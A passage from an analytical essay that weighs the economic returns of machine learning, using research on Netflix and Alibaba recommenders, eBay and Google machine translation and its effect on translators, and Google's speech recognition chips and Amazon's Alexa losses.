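|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |
| Popularity | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random choice | −16% | −2.5% |

All changes are relative to Netflix's system in 2025. The last column uses the sum of the titles' squared shares of viewing, which rises when a few titles attract most of the audience.

Matrix factorisation alone would give Netflix 8 of the 12 percentage points of engagement that its current system gains over a popularity list, or about two-thirds. Everything Netflix has added since supplies the other third. The LessWrong commenter who called deep learning a "marginal value add" in recommenders was right that older machine learning produced most of the gain, although 4% of engagement is a lot for a company with hundreds of millions of subscribers.

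Even the one-third share may overstate the contribution of the newer methods. The researchers used a plain, untuned version of matrix factorisation, whereas the system Netflix ran in 2015 combined many algorithms. A well-tuned older system would probably lose less than 4%.

#### How the model separates taste from recommendation

Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to enjoy them. A simple comparison with people who did not see a recommendation would therefore exaggerate its effect, as similar comparisons did for Facebook's advertisements.

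The researchers' model gives each title a score for each person. The score is the match between the person's tastes and the title, plus a bonus if the title appears among the person's recommendations. The bonus varies with the title and its place on the page. The probability of choosing a title is

e^(its score) / (1 + the sum of e^(score) over all titles)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing. Suppose there are only two titles, a thriller and a comedy, and each has a score of −2. A person chooses each with a probability of 10.7% and watches nothing 78.7% of the time. If Netflix recommends the thriller and this adds 1 to its score, the probability for the thriller rises to 24.5% and the probability for the comedy falls to 9.0%. The thriller gains almost 14 percentage points, but total viewing gains only 12, because some of the thriller's audience would have watched the comedy.

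To estimate the bonus, the researchers assume that after accounting for the data available to the recommender on the person, the title and the moment, any remaining differences in what people are recommended are as good as random. Netflix creates some of these differences deliberately, by varying recommendations to learn how people respond. If two people have the same history and only one happens to be recommended a documentary, the difference in their viewing can be attributed to the recommendation. The assumption would fail if Netflix's system used information that the researchers' model lacked. For example, someone who had just watched a trailer might be more likely to be recommended the film and more likely to watch it anyway.

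The researchers checked the model against an experiment. For five weeks, Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. In each group it showed one category of titles more often, such as films or unscripted programmes, and showed some other titles less often. The researchers then measured where the lost viewing went. If a title loses 100 views and a comedy gains 20 of them, the diversion ratio to that comedy is 20%. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones and an R² of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Fitting the model to data from the randomised experiments also gave similar estimates of the bonus, which is good evidence that the researchers' assumption is roughly correct.

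The check provides less support for the 12% figure, because the experiment changed the recommendations about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, whereas a popularity list would replace nearly all of them. A model that predicts the effects of small changes well could still predict the effects of large ones badly. Zielnicki and colleagues think the true losses would probably be larger than their estimates, because people would learn to distrust a worse recommender.

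But the simulation also keeps the catalogue fixed, which could make the losses look too large. In Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026), Aridor says that many titles would probably attract few viewers if Netflix did not recommend them to the right people. A company with only a popularity list would have little reason to buy those titles, and could win back some of the lost viewing by spending the money on programmes with broader appeal.

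### Who would have watched anyway

Zielnicki and colleagues also examined why people who receive a recommendation are so much more likely to watch the title than an average person who doesn't. They divided the difference into three parts:

- **Selection (51.3%):** the people Netflix chose were already more likely to watch the title.
- **Exposure (6.8%):** a recommendation makes even an average person more likely to watch.
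- **Targeting (41.9%):** the people Netflix chose respond more strongly to the recommendation than an average person would.

An illustration with numbers chosen to fit these percentages shows how the calculation works.

| Viewers per 10,000 people | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 10 | 30 |
| People Netflix chose | 161 | 304 |

The total difference is 304 − 10 = 294 viewers. Selection accounts for 161 − 10 = 151 of them, and exposure accounts for 30 − 10 = 20. The targeting effect accounts for the other 123, because the recommendation adds 143 viewers among the people Netflix chose, compared with 20 among average people.

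Of the 304 people who watched after seeing the recommendation, 161 would have watched without it. The recommendation led the other 143 to watch, but some of them would otherwise have watched something else on Netflix. This is how engagement can fall by only 16% when random choices replace a system that influences 80% of viewing hours.

Targeting helps moderately popular titles most. Viewers find a huge hit with little help, and a very obscure title may suit too few people for the system to find them. With matrix factorisation, the three parts would be roughly equal, which suggests that Netflix's newer methods are better at finding people whom a recommendation will influence.

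Netflix has begun to use the same distinction in its daily work. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a method for estimating how much viewing Netflix would lose if it replaced a row of titles on the home page with the next-best choice. They compared their estimates with the results of 11 A/B tests in which Netflix removed rows, and found an R² of 0.82.

### The 2025 holdback

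*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a holdback experiment that Netflix ran on 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days between February and April 2025. Netflix withheld routine improvements from one group, such as changes to the design of the ranking models, the information they used and the weight they gave to different viewer actions.

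The group with the improvements watched for 0.37% more hours, played something on 0.21% more days, and played 1.2% more distinct titles. For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.37% is about 27 more seconds a day. For someone who uses Netflix on 20 days a month, 0.21% is about one extra day every two years.

These effects are small because the baseline was Netflix's own system from at most two months earlier, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of having a recommender. Aridor and colleagues note that 0.21% is about 5% of the loss that the simulation predicts if Netflix returned to matrix factorisation.

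At that pace, Netflix would gain 4% in a little over three years, but the simulated gap of 4% represents about a decade of progress. The two months may have been unusually productive, or later improvements may replace earlier ones instead of adding to them. The simulation may also underestimate the gap. Multiplying the two-month result by six is therefore an unreliable way to estimate Netflix's annual rate of improvement.

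All six researchers on the holdback study worked for Netflix at the time. Of the six people who worked on the simulation, five were employees with a financial stake in the company and one was a paid contractor. Random assignment and a sample of 8.5 million people make the holdback result hard to dismiss, but Netflix runs such tests periodically and outsiders have seen only this one in detail. The holdback researchers were mainly interested in which titles people watched, so they had less reason to pick a test with an unusually large gain. The simulation leaves more room for judgement, because its results depend on how the researchers built the model and the older recommenders.

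### Alibaba's recommendations without personal data

Neither Netflix study showed real viewers a list ranked by popularity. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* describes a similar experiment that the Chinese shopping company Alibaba ran on one day in the summer of 2019. Alibaba randomly divided 555,800 customers into two groups. One group saw the usual personalised products on the home page. For the other, the same algorithm could not use any personal data, such as age or past purchases, so it recommended products that were popular overall.

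CKGSB (2024), the lead researcher's business school, reports that the share of recommended products that people clicked on fell by 75.3%, and that the value of sales through the recommendations fell by 81.1%. The number of different products on display dropped from 4 million to about 280,000. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales through the recommendations, compared with 79% for leading sellers.

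But customers who can't find a product on the home page can still search for it. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also tracked what the same customers bought through search. For every $100 the personalised group spent through the two channels, about $13 came from recommendations and $87 from search. Without personal data, customers spent about $2.50 through recommendations and $92.60 through search. Combined sales therefore fell by about 5%, although sales through recommendations fell by 81%.

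The 5% figure is uncertain because purchases vary so much between customers. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a loss of about 11% to a gain of about 1%. The experiment also lasted only a day, and over a longer period customers who had to search for everything might get used to it or start shopping elsewhere.

When the popularity-based page showed 91% fewer clothes, people looked at 9% more clothes in the search results. The page also showed about four times as much furniture as before, and people looked at 26% more furniture in search. Recommendations can therefore replace searches or prompt them. A company that counts only clicks on its recommendations will credit them with sales that would have happened through search anyway, and will miss sales from searches that a recommendation prompted.

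### From viewing to profit

Alibaba's experiment measured sales, but Netflix's researchers measured viewing and had to convert it into money. Zielnicki and colleagues use internal estimates to argue that returning to matrix factorisation would now cost Netflix about as much as switching from matrix factorisation to popularity-based recommendations would have cost in 2015. Aridor and colleagues put that earlier cost at more than $1 billion, citing a 2015 paper by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt. But that paper's $1 billion estimate covered personalisation and recommendations as a whole, so the later studies give it a more specific meaning than it originally had.

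If they are right, losing 4% of engagement would cost Netflix at least $1 billion a year, or about 2% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $45 billion. At the same rate, the holdback's 0.21% gain would be worth about $50 million a year. A hypothetical team of 200 engineers, at $500,000 each per year, would cost about $17 million for two months. The gain would repay that in four months if it lasted, excluding computing costs, which Netflix does not publish.

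The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that revenue rises in proportion to viewing. A member who already watches every evening is unlikely to cancel, so another half-hour of viewing adds almost no revenue. The same half-hour could matter a great deal for a member who has watched nothing for three weeks and is about to cancel. The average increase in viewing is not enough to tell which of these members watched more, and Aridor and colleagues do not report an effect on cancellations or revenue.

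### From viewing to welfare

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that a subscription company has nearly the same interests as its customers. Members can cancel at any time, so Netflix should earn the most by giving them the most value. The argument is reasonable, and stronger than one a company paid only by advertisers could make. It is weaker for people who forget to cancel or who watch more than they would like.

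Viewing time can also leave out benefits to subscribers. If a better recommender saved each of Netflix's 300 million subscribers ten seconds of browsing a day, together they would save about 830,000 hours a day. At $10 an hour, this would be worth about $3 billion a year in consumer surplus, even if nobody watched more. Someone who spends the same two hours on a better film also benefits, though their viewing time stays the same.

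Zielnicki and colleagues decline to estimate the benefit to users, because a recommendation can increase viewing for several reasons, with different implications for welfare. The holdback offers some indirect evidence. People with the improved recommender gave 0.57% more positive ratings and found 1.3% more titles that they watched for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter. But they also abandoned more titles, and the share of plays that reached half an hour fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that people would often have skipped the extra plays if the recommendations had been a little worse.

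## Machine translation at eBay and Google

In 2014 eBay replaced the software that translated between its Spanish-speaking buyers and American sellers, and three economists measured how sales changed. Sales are a closer measure of income than Netflix's viewing figures. Google Translate is a much larger service, but most people use it for free, so Google's revenue is a poor measure of its value. The sceptical commenter on LessWrong accepted translation as one of deep learning's few successes, though eBay's 2014 system used an older kind of machine learning.

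### Joining phrases and modelling sentences

Statistical translation starts with texts that people have already translated. A program counts how often each short phrase in one language corresponds to each phrase in the other. It also counts which sequences of words are common in the language it translates into. To translate a new sentence, it divides the sentence into phrases, looks up the possible translations of each and chooses the combination with the highest

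probability that the phrases match × probability of the resulting word sequence

In this invented example, the program translates the Spanish search "ropa femenina". It has found that "ropa" corresponds to "clothes" 50% of the time and "clothing" 40%, and "femenina" to "female" 60% of the time and "women's" 30%. In English text, "women's clothing" is 100 times as common as "clothes female".

| Candidate | Phrase match | Relative frequency in English | Product |
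|---|---|---|---|
| clothes female | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 1 | 0.3 |
| women's clothing | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 100 | 12 |

The program chooses "women's clothing", although each of its words is the less likely match.

These counts cover only a few words at a time. In "She sat on the bank for an hour and watched the river", the word "river" shows which kind of bank is meant, but it comes seven words after "bank". A program that translates "on the bank" as a unit may choose the French *banque* (a financial bank) instead of *rive* (a riverbank).

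Neural translation uses the whole sentence. One part of a neural network turns each source word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. Another part writes the translation one word at a time, and calculates the probability of each possible next word from the source sentence and the words it has already written:

P(translation) = P(word 1 | source) × P(word 2 | source, word 1) × …

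Before choosing each word of a translation, the network gives every word in the source sentence a weight. When translating "bank" into French, for example, it can give "river" a large weight to help it choose between *banque* and *rive*. Newer recommenders weight the titles in a viewing history in much the same way.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) gives three reasons why neural systems had been less accurate than phrase-based ones in practice. The neural systems were slow, handled rare words badly and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated. Google's engineers used custom chips to make their system faster, divided rare words into pieces, such as "fe" and "ud" for "feud", and penalised translations that left out some of the source.

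### What eBay changed

When someone in Peru searched eBay for "celulares", the site translated the query into English, searched the American listings and translated the titles it found into Spanish. eBay used Microsoft's Bing Translator for both translations until 2014, when it switched to its own system for queries in May and for titles in July.

*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) describes how eBay compared its new translation system with Bing on the site's 500 most frequent queries. At least two of three linguists accepted 91.4% of the eBay system's translations and 84.4% of Bing's. For example, Bing translated "celulares" as "cellular", while eBay's system produced "cell phones". For item titles, the share of acceptable translations rose from 82% to 90%, according to Dizikes's 2019 MIT News article, *When machine learning packs an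 economic punch*.

Small differences in wording can greatly change what a search returns. Guha and Heger (2014), in *Machine Translation for Global E-Commerce on eBay*, give the example of a Russian query that could correctly be translated as "bags of genuine leather" or "genuine leather bags". The first translation returned 160 items and the second 47,000.

Guha and Heger, who worked on the system at eBay, call it a "standard phrase-based system" built with Moses, an open-source toolkit for statistical translation. The study of eBay's exports is therefore evidence for machine learning but not for deep learning. The baseline, Bing Translator, also relied on machine learning, so the study measures the gain from replacing one machine-learning system with a better one. The gain over a site with no translation would probably have been larger.

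Some of the improvement may also have come from speed. Guha and Heger report that unsuccessful queries fell by 45% and credit the in-house system with helping to meet eBay's strict limits on response time.

### How much exports rose

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US exports on eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America before and after eBay introduced the new translation system, then adjusted for the change in exports to countries without it. If exports to Peru grew by 30% and exports to Japan by 10%, the estimated effect of the system would be about 18% (1.30/1.10 = 1.18). This comparison removes permanent differences between countries and seasonal changes that affect them all, such as Christmas shopping.

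The researchers also used other control groups and repeated the analysis for exports from Britain and Ireland to France, Italy and Spain, where eBay introduced the system in July 2014.

| Exports on eBay | Compared with | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US to Latin America, quantity | US exports on eBay to other countries | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| US to Latin America, value | US exports on eBay to other countries | 13.1% | 17.0% |
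| US to Latin America, value | All US exports to the same Latin American countries | 11.8% | 13.3% |
| US to Latin America, quantity | US exports on eBay to Brazil | 20.3% | 55.3% |
| Britain and Ireland to France, Italy and Spain, quantity | Their exports on eBay to other countries | 13.9% | 13.6% |

The Brazilian comparison is the least reliable. Guha and Heger state that eBay was also translating into Portuguese for Brazil in 2014, so Brazil was not an untreated country, and a translation system does not explain a jump from 20.3% to 55.3%. The results for Russia are also doubtful. The estimated effect on its imports was 17.1% with one control group and a statistically insignificant 5.8% with another, and Russia's annexation of Crimea disrupted trade soon after the launch there.

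The increase in exports to Latin America was about 5% in each of the first four months, too small to distinguish from chance. It reached 15% in the fifth month and 28% in the twelfth. The researchers attribute the delay to sellers, who did not offer more items abroad until after the first three months. The full gain therefore required people to respond to the software, although eBay did not have to reorganise its business.

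### Why the published figure is lower

The abstract of the working paper gives the increase as 17.5%. The version that Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) published under the same title in *Management Science* gives it as 10.9%. A switch from quantity to value does not fully explain the difference, because the working paper had already put the increase in value at 13.1%.

The most likely explanation is a change of method. The World Economic Forum's *What eBay tells us about AI, language and trade* (2019) describes two approaches in the published study. One compares countries, as before. The other compares items with long titles to items with short ones, on the theory that better translation should help most where there is more to translate, whereas more marketing in Latin America should raise sales of both.

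Dizikes reports that exports rose by 1.06% for each additional word in the title. At that rate, exports would rise by 10.9% for a title of 10.3 words, a plausible average for eBay. The equivalent estimate in the working paper was 5.4% for every item plus 1.3% per word, or about 18% for a ten-word title. If the published figure was the per-word effect multiplied by the average title length, it left out any gain that did not depend on length.

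The 10.9% figure is therefore the more conservative estimate. It excludes the effects of extra marketing, but it may also exclude some of the benefit of better query translation, which helps people find items with short titles too.

### Which products and buyers gained most

| Group | Increase in quantity |
|---|---|
| Products without a standard identifier, such as clothing, art and antiques | 18.7% |
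| Products with one, such as books and mobile phones | 12.5% |
| Items under $10 | 19.3% |
| Items of $200 or more | 13.4% |
| Less experienced buyers | 17.6% |
| Buyers who had spent at least $2,500 in the previous year | 11.5% |

These figures come from the working paper and cover the first six months. The pattern fits the idea that translation saves buyers effort. A buyer can recognise an iPhone from its model number in any language but needs a description to judge a second-hand coat. Having to decipher a title also discourages people more when the item costs $8 than when it costs $300. Experienced buyers may already have known some English or used another translation tool.

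The pattern is better evidence against the marketing explanation than the researchers' direct test, which measured new registrations in Latin America. They found no significant increase, but the estimate was so imprecise that registrations could have risen by a quarter. In the comparison with all US exports, eBay's exports had also diverged by 10% to 13% seven and eight months before the launch, about as much as the effect the study reports. The main comparison, with other countries on eBay, had no significant gap of this kind.

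### What the study leaves out

Higher exports do not necessarily mean higher profit for eBay. It earns a commission on sales, and neither the value of its exports to Latin America nor the cost of the system is public. If those exports had been a hypothetical $500 million a year, a 13.1% increase would have added about $65 million of sales, and a 10% commission would have brought eBay $6.5 million. Guha and Heger thank 32 colleagues, and if all 34 people had worked on translation full time at $200,000 each, they would have cost $6.8 million a year. On those assumptions, eBay would have needed income from its other markets, or savings on Bing Translator, to cover the cost of the system.

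Buyers and sellers received most of the value. The quantity sold rose faster than sales revenue, so the average price fell by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that competition between American sellers reduced prices, in which case buyers would have gained from lower prices as well as from translation. But sales of cheap items also increased the most, so the average could have fallen without any item becoming cheaper.

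The study also cannot distinguish new trade from trade that moved to eBay. A buyer in Colombia who finds a camera lens on eBay might otherwise have bought it from Amazon or a shop in Bogotá. National statistics would not show the difference, because eBay handled only 1.38% of US exports in the kinds of goods it sells. Even if all of its 13.1% gain were new trade, total exports of those goods would rise by less than 0.2%.

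The result also may not apply to other languages. Translation systems can learn from a huge supply of translated text in English and Spanish, and the European results come from similarly well-supplied languages. Brynjolfsson himself warned against generalising too far, telling Dizikes that eBay needed few other changes to benefit, whereas most uses of machine learning require complicated ones.

### Google's change to neural translation

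Google Translate was also statistical when it began in 2006. Google switched it to neural networks in 2016, after Wu and colleagues tested the new system against the old one and against human translators. For each pair of languages, they took 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. People fluent in both languages rated each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap closed |
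|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

The percentages show how much the new system narrowed the gap between the old system and the human translators. Google summarised them as a 60% reduction in translation errors, although nobody counted errors. Measured against a perfect score instead, the shortfall fell by 49% for English to Spanish and by only 25% for Chinese to English. The test sentences were also short, simple and out of context, so the results are little evidence of how well the system translates contracts or novels.

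Google's improvement was still large, and the baseline was a statistical system that the company had developed for a decade. This is good evidence that deep learning translates better than the older method. The eBay study estimated the economic value of a smaller improvement, but the Google results include no such estimate.

General-purpose language models are now also used for translation. Yao (2026), in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*, writes that Google Translate uses the company's Gemini models. In August 2025, the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) compared entries to an annual translation contest. For English to Chinese, a specialised model came first with 7 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than the largest language models have. Gemini 2.5 Pro came third and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fifth.

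Those scores call for caution because software produced them. When Wu and colleagues trained their English-to-French system to do better on a standard automatic measure, its score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but its average human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The general models in the 2025 ranking are also out of date. Google began releasing Gemini 4 Live Translate, a new speech-translation model that covers more than 70 languages, on 2 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *Gemini 4 Live Translate Arrives in Google Translate*.

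A company that has already built a general model can offer translation at little extra cost. Translation's contribution becomes harder to measure, however, because the same model is also used to answer questions and write software.

### A valuable service with little revenue

Yao reports that each month more than a billion people use Google to translate about a trillion words. If professional translators charged 10 cents a word, this work would cost $100 billion a month. That figure greatly exaggerates the value, because few people would pay $5 to read a 50-word restaurant review. But if the average user were willing to pay just $1 a month, the consumer surplus would be $12 billion a year.

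Google can't collect most of that money. Translating one more message costs very little, and Microsoft and several chatbot companies also translate for free. If Google charged $1 a month, many of its users would leave. This competition pushes the price towards the cost of providing the service, however much people value it, and users keep the difference between that value and the price.

Free translation can still earn money indirectly, by bringing people to Google's search engine and phones. Google could measure this effect by withholding translation from some users. It also sells some translation to businesses. Vesti.az's *Google встроила Gemini в свой переводчик* reports that in June 2026 Google gave developers access to the model behind its live translation. It also reports that Google offered live translation in its video-meeting service first to certain subscribers of Workspace, its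 paid office software.

Machine translation is almost certainly "economically proven" if that means people gain more from it than it costs to provide, but the number of users doesn't show whether Google got back what it spent.

Much of the surplus also comes from the technology rather than from Google. If Google Translate closed, most people could switch to another free service within minutes. They would lose only the difference in quality and convenience, which is far less than they would lose if machine translation disappeared.

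### Translators' jobs and pay

Some of the users' gain comes at the expense of translators. If a shop used to pay $100 to have a leaflet translated and now gets an equally good translation free, the shop gains $100 and the translator loses $100. Society gains only the translator's time, which is now available for other work.

Most machine translation, however, replaces no paid work. Guha and Heger report that eBay translated about 820 million characters a day in 2014, or roughly 137 million words. At 10 cents a word, human translators would have charged $5 billion a year. eBay's entire international trade that year was worth about $14 billion, so it would never have hired them.

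In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) studied how Google Translate affected US jobs after it became available as a phone app in 2010. They compared 695 local labour markets and found that translator employment fell in areas that used the service more, relative to areas that used it less. Because these areas may differ in other ways, the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use the app but should have no other connection with translators' jobs. This analysis supported the same conclusion, though nobody can fully verify that there is no other connection. They also found that better machine translation reduced demand for foreign-language skills in other occupations.

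The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth in the number of translators and interpreters nearly stopped around 2010. Their pay, relative to the average for the whole economy, peaked at about the same time and then declined. More recently, the number of translators has begun to fall. The timing alone is weak evidence of a cause, but it is consistent with the comparison between areas. Google Translate still used statistical methods in 2010, so if it caused the slowdown, it began to affect translators before it used deep learning.

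Google's later switch to neural translation is a more direct test because it reached different languages at different times. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that compared language pairs on an online freelance platform before and after the switch. Routine translation jobs fell by 13% to 20%. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a seminar abstract that appears to describe the same research, adds that standardised work suffered more than creative work. The study counted transactions on one platform, so it does not show how much income translators lost.

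*Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) objects that translators' past work became training data for systems that now reduce the market value of their work. eBay did pay people to translate sample queries and titles for training, but it also used translations from public sources, such as European Parliament proceedings.

The more hopeful view is that cheaper translation increases the demand for it. Whether translators earn more overall depends on how much extra text companies want people to check. A company might pay translators 10 cents a word for a million words a year, or $100,000. If a machine writes the first draft, translators work faster and might charge 4 cents. They would then earn more in total if the company ordered three million words, for $120,000, but less if it ordered only 1.5 million, for $60,000.

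*Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper, discusses how translation software may complement language professionals as well as replace them, partly because the software still made many mistakes. But the paper used job advertisements from 2015 to 2019, and the software has improved a great deal since.

Evidence from the wider labour market is also more encouraging. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings rose in occupations more exposed to language models, with no systematic change in unemployment. These results are averages across many occupations, so translators could still have suffered losses. The eBay figures suggest that cheaper translation leads to far more translation, but machines did nearly all of the extra work. The evidence that machines are replacing human translators is stronger, especially in routine written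 work.

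## Speech recognition and voice assistants at Google and Amazon

Even the sceptical commenter on LessWrong accepted transcription as a real success of deep learning. Amazon put speech recognition into hundreds of millions of homes through its voice assistant, Alexa, and lost billions of dollars on the devices. Doctors and call centres use the same technology for work that somebody already pays for, where the returns are easier to find.

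### From sound to text

A microphone measures air pressure thousands of times a second. A traditional recogniser cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, usually starting a new one every hundredth of a second, and calculates the energy at different pitches in each slice. An acoustic model then estimates how well each slice matches each speech sound, such as the "s" in "sun". A pronunciation dictionary connects sounds to words, and a language model estimates how common each sequence of words is. As in statistical translation, the program multiplies the two models' probabilities and chooses the words with the highest product.

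Suppose someone asks for "a pint of ice cream", but the sounds match "I scream" slightly better, with a score of 0.4 against 0.3. The program still chooses "ice cream" if it takes into account that "a pint of ice cream" is 10,000 times as common as "a pint of I scream".

Until about 2012, most acoustic models described each speech sound with a mixture of bell curves, which represented the typical energy at each pitch and how much it varied. Another statistical method, the hidden Markov model, allowed for differences in how long people hold a sound. Both learned from recordings, so the older recognisers already used machine learning. At first, deep neural networks replaced only the bell curves. They processed a longer stretch of the recording at once, which helps because neighbouring sounds affect pronunciation, as with the "t" in "tea" and "tree".

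Many newer recognisers replace these separate parts with a single neural network, which outputs the text piece by piece, much as a neural translation system does.

### Word error rate

Engineers compare a recogniser's output with a careful human transcript and calculate

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose someone says the ten words "please set a timer for ten minutes and play jazz", and the recogniser transcribes them as "please set timer for ten minutes and then play jars". It has deleted "a", inserted "then" and substituted "jars" for "jazz", so its word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. Only the last error matters to the user. A recogniser that wrote "two minutes" and got everything else right would have an error rate of 10%, but the timer would go off eight minutes early.

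Small reductions in the word error rate can make a recogniser much more likely to get a whole spoken command right. If errors were independent, a recogniser with a 16% error rate would transcribe a ten-word command perfectly only 17% of the time, compared with 60% at a 5% error rate. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, so both figures are probably too low, but the improvement helps explain why voice assistants became practical when they did.

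*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) states that deep networks cut word error rates by 30% compared with traditional approaches, the biggest gain in 20 years. A reduction of that size would turn 20 errors per 100 words into 14. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton and colleagues, 2012) reports that the error rate for Google's own voice input was 12.3% with a neural network and 16.0% with the older method, a reduction of 23%. The older method was a strong baseline, since it had learned from far more recordings.

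Google later announced that its error rate had fallen from 23% in 2013 to 8% in 2015 and 4.9% in 2017. The 2013 figure is higher than the 2012 figure, so the company must have used a different test. The series is therefore better evidence that accuracy improved than of how much it improved.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests many speech recognisers in the same way. By March 2026 the best average error rate on short English clips was 5.42%, and a Google model scored 6.42%. The clips come from sources such as audiobooks, business meetings and speeches in the European Parliament. Clean recordings of people reading aloud are much easier to recognise. Gains reported in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) imply error rates of about 1.2% on clean audiobooks and 2.2%, nearly double, on audiobooks with modest noise.

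How well recognisers handle accents is harder to judge from an average error rate. The leaderboard's test of long recordings includes company earnings calls with speakers from many countries and interviews with African American speakers. The best recogniser had a word error rate of 7.32% on this test, and an older Google model had 13.0%. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested systems from five companies, including Google and Amazon, and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Recognisers have improved greatly since then, but a low average can still hide such a gap.

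### Why Google built its own chip

Better speech recognition was expensive to run. Jouppi and colleagues recount that Google had discussed special-purpose chips since 2006 but decided against them, because the few programs that could use them ran almost free on spare capacity in its data centres. Google changed its mind in 2013, after projecting that if people used voice search for three minutes a day and it recognised their speech with deep networks, its data centres would have to double to meet the demand for computation.

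The projection estimated the cost to Google if people talked to their phones that much, and Google could not have known whether they would. It started an urgent project to build a chip that would do ten times as much neural-network work per dollar as a graphics processor. Google designed, built and deployed the first of these chips, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 15 months.

Running a neural network mostly involves multiplying numbers and adding up the results. The TPU has 65,536 small units that do this simultaneously. It uses eight-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for a trained network. Multiplying two of them can take a sixth of the energy needed to multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers. On Google's workload, the chip was on average about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU Google compared it with, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt.

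The chip lowered the cost of running the model in the net-value formula. As an invented example, suppose that the extra data centres would have cost $10 billion with ordinary processors and that voice search would have brought in $2 billion. Google would have lost $8 billion, even with an excellent recogniser. If its new chips cut the cost to $1 billion, the same recogniser would earn $1 billion. Google's actual fear of having to double its data centres shows that running costs can decide whether a model is profitable.

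The revenue from voice search is harder to estimate, because a spoken query adds to Google's income only if the person would otherwise not have typed it or would have used another company's service. The TPU's benefits also extend well beyond speech. By July 2016, its main workloads included RankBrain, one of the learned signals in Google's search engine, and part of Google's translation system. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the chips' whole value or whole cost to speech recognition.

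Speech recognition itself has since become cheap. The most accurate model on the short-clip leaderboard transcribes 525 hours of audio per hour on a single Nvidia A100 chip when it processes many recordings together. At a hypothetical $2 an hour for the chip, transcribing an hour of speech costs less than half a cent in chip time.

### Alexa's losses

Amazon launched the Echo, a speaker that responds when users say "Alexa", in 2014. The company sold Echos at or below cost and expected to profit later, when customers used them to shop. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024, reports that there were more than 500 million Alexa-enabled devices worldwide and that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021.

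The loss figure comes from internal documents and covers all of Amazon's devices, including Kindle e-readers, Fire TV sticks, Ring doorbells and a home robot that cost more than $1 billion to develop. The article gives no separate figure for Alexa. Since it describes the Kindle and Ring as profitable, the losses must have come from the other products, and Echo was prominent among them. Fortune (2022) cites an earlier report of annual losses above $5 billion, published as Amazon prepared to lay off roughly 10,000 people, with the largest share of the cuts in the devices division.

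People used the Echo mostly for free services such as alarms and weather forecasts. A former senior employee recalled the worry that "we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer". Former members of the Alexa shopping team said it brought in no meaningful revenue. Amazon limited advertisements through the speakers because they annoyed customers. It could not easily raise the Echo's price either, because Google was selling its own speakers very cheaply.

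As a rough calculation, a loss of $5 billion a year spread over 500 million devices is $10 per device. If Amazon kept 5 cents of each extra dollar of sales, every device would have to generate $200 of additional shopping a year to cover that loss. Reordering a $6 bottle of detergent by voice adds nothing to that total if the customer would otherwise have reordered it on a phone. The figure for an Echo alone could be quite different, because the losses include other products and the device count is from 2024.

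Alexa's failure to earn money had little to do with speech recognition errors. Even with perfect recognition, Alexa would have been a poor way to choose a coat, because customers could not see the coat, and they could already repeat an order by pressing a button on a screen.

### How Amazon valued the Echo

Amazon kept investing partly because of an internal measure called downstream impact. A team of economists developed it in 2011 to estimate what a product is worth to the rest of the company, based on what customers spend after they buy it. The measure makes sense for a Kindle, whose owners later buy electronic books from Amazon.

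The measure worked badly for the Echo. People the Journal interviewed said that the devices team claimed the top of the estimated range, and that two teams could claim the same income. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's membership programme, both devices' teams could take credit. If each claimed $80 of a $139 subscription, Amazon's internal estimates would show $160 of value from $139 of revenue.

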